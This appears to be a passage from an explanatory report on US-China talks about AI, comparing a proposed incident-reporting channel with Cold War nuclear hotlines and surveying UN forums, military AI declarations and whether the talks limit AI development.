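Johnson knew where his planes were going, and the Soviets could watch them. In an AI incident, both sides may lack that kind of knowledge. The American government might not know which company's agents were responsible, and Chinese officials would have little way to check its explanation. Agents can also do a lot of damage before the two presidents can exchange messages. Most warnings would therefore have to go between technical staff, although Sisson thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems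 should quickly reach both leaders.

The superpowers also needed more than the direct line they set up in 1963. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanently staffed centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange notices about missile launches and other matters. The AI channel would need a duty to report and permanent staff from the start.

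A channel between Washington and Beijing would also fail when they most needed it if either government refused to answer during a dispute. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined.

### The United Nations and other forums

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and every UN member can discuss it at the dialogue's meetings, planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can make binding rules, and both leave out military AI. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

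The United States has also become less willing to support declarations on military AI. It backed UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but in November 2025 it was one of five countries that voted against one in a General Assembly committee, while 156 voted for it. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a military AI summit in Spain signed principles that included human responsibility for weapons using AI. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the agreement Bessent described nine months later was about much the same idea.

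At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". He may still accept a bilateral channel, since it would not give other countries a vote on what American companies do. But he is unlikely to accept limits written at the UN, where Beijing says it wants them written.

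### Does any of this limit what either side builds?

The two governments have not capped the number of chips in a data centre, the computing power used to train a model or the abilities a model may have. Nor have they agreed on a test that could stop a company from releasing a model. Their promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions concern how armed forces use AI, and the incident channel would mostly be used to report things that had already gone wrong.

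People who see the talks as a first step think it is too early to expect limits. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risks was the "low-hanging fruit". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials see a more immediate benefit, because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities from the talks. The risk of revealing such information also gives Beijing a reason to say little.

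The incident channel could lead to rules for companies. To make it work, both governments would have to define a serious incident and require companies to report one. Abiri wants them to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system. If the two countries agreed on such requirements and enforced them, they would be restricting what their companies could put on the market for the first time.

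The argument that nothing has changed is based on what both governments are doing outside the talks. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. When Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions in an interview, he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said that competition would not affect the agreement, a promise that is easier to make if the agreement does not restrict competition. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

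Cold War history gives some support to both views. The superpowers signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than two months after agreeing on the hotline, but they had been negotiating over tests for years. They did not limit their missile launchers until 1972, almost nine years after the hotline agreement, and built thousands of nuclear weapons in the meantime. If the United States and China took as long, they would first limit their most powerful AI in 2035.

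The talks could still prevent a war that starts with a misunderstood accident, even if they never limit what anyone builds. But the channel has to work first, and on 10 November Bessent was still saying that the two countries were establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each government could start requiring its own companies to report incidents without waiting for the other.
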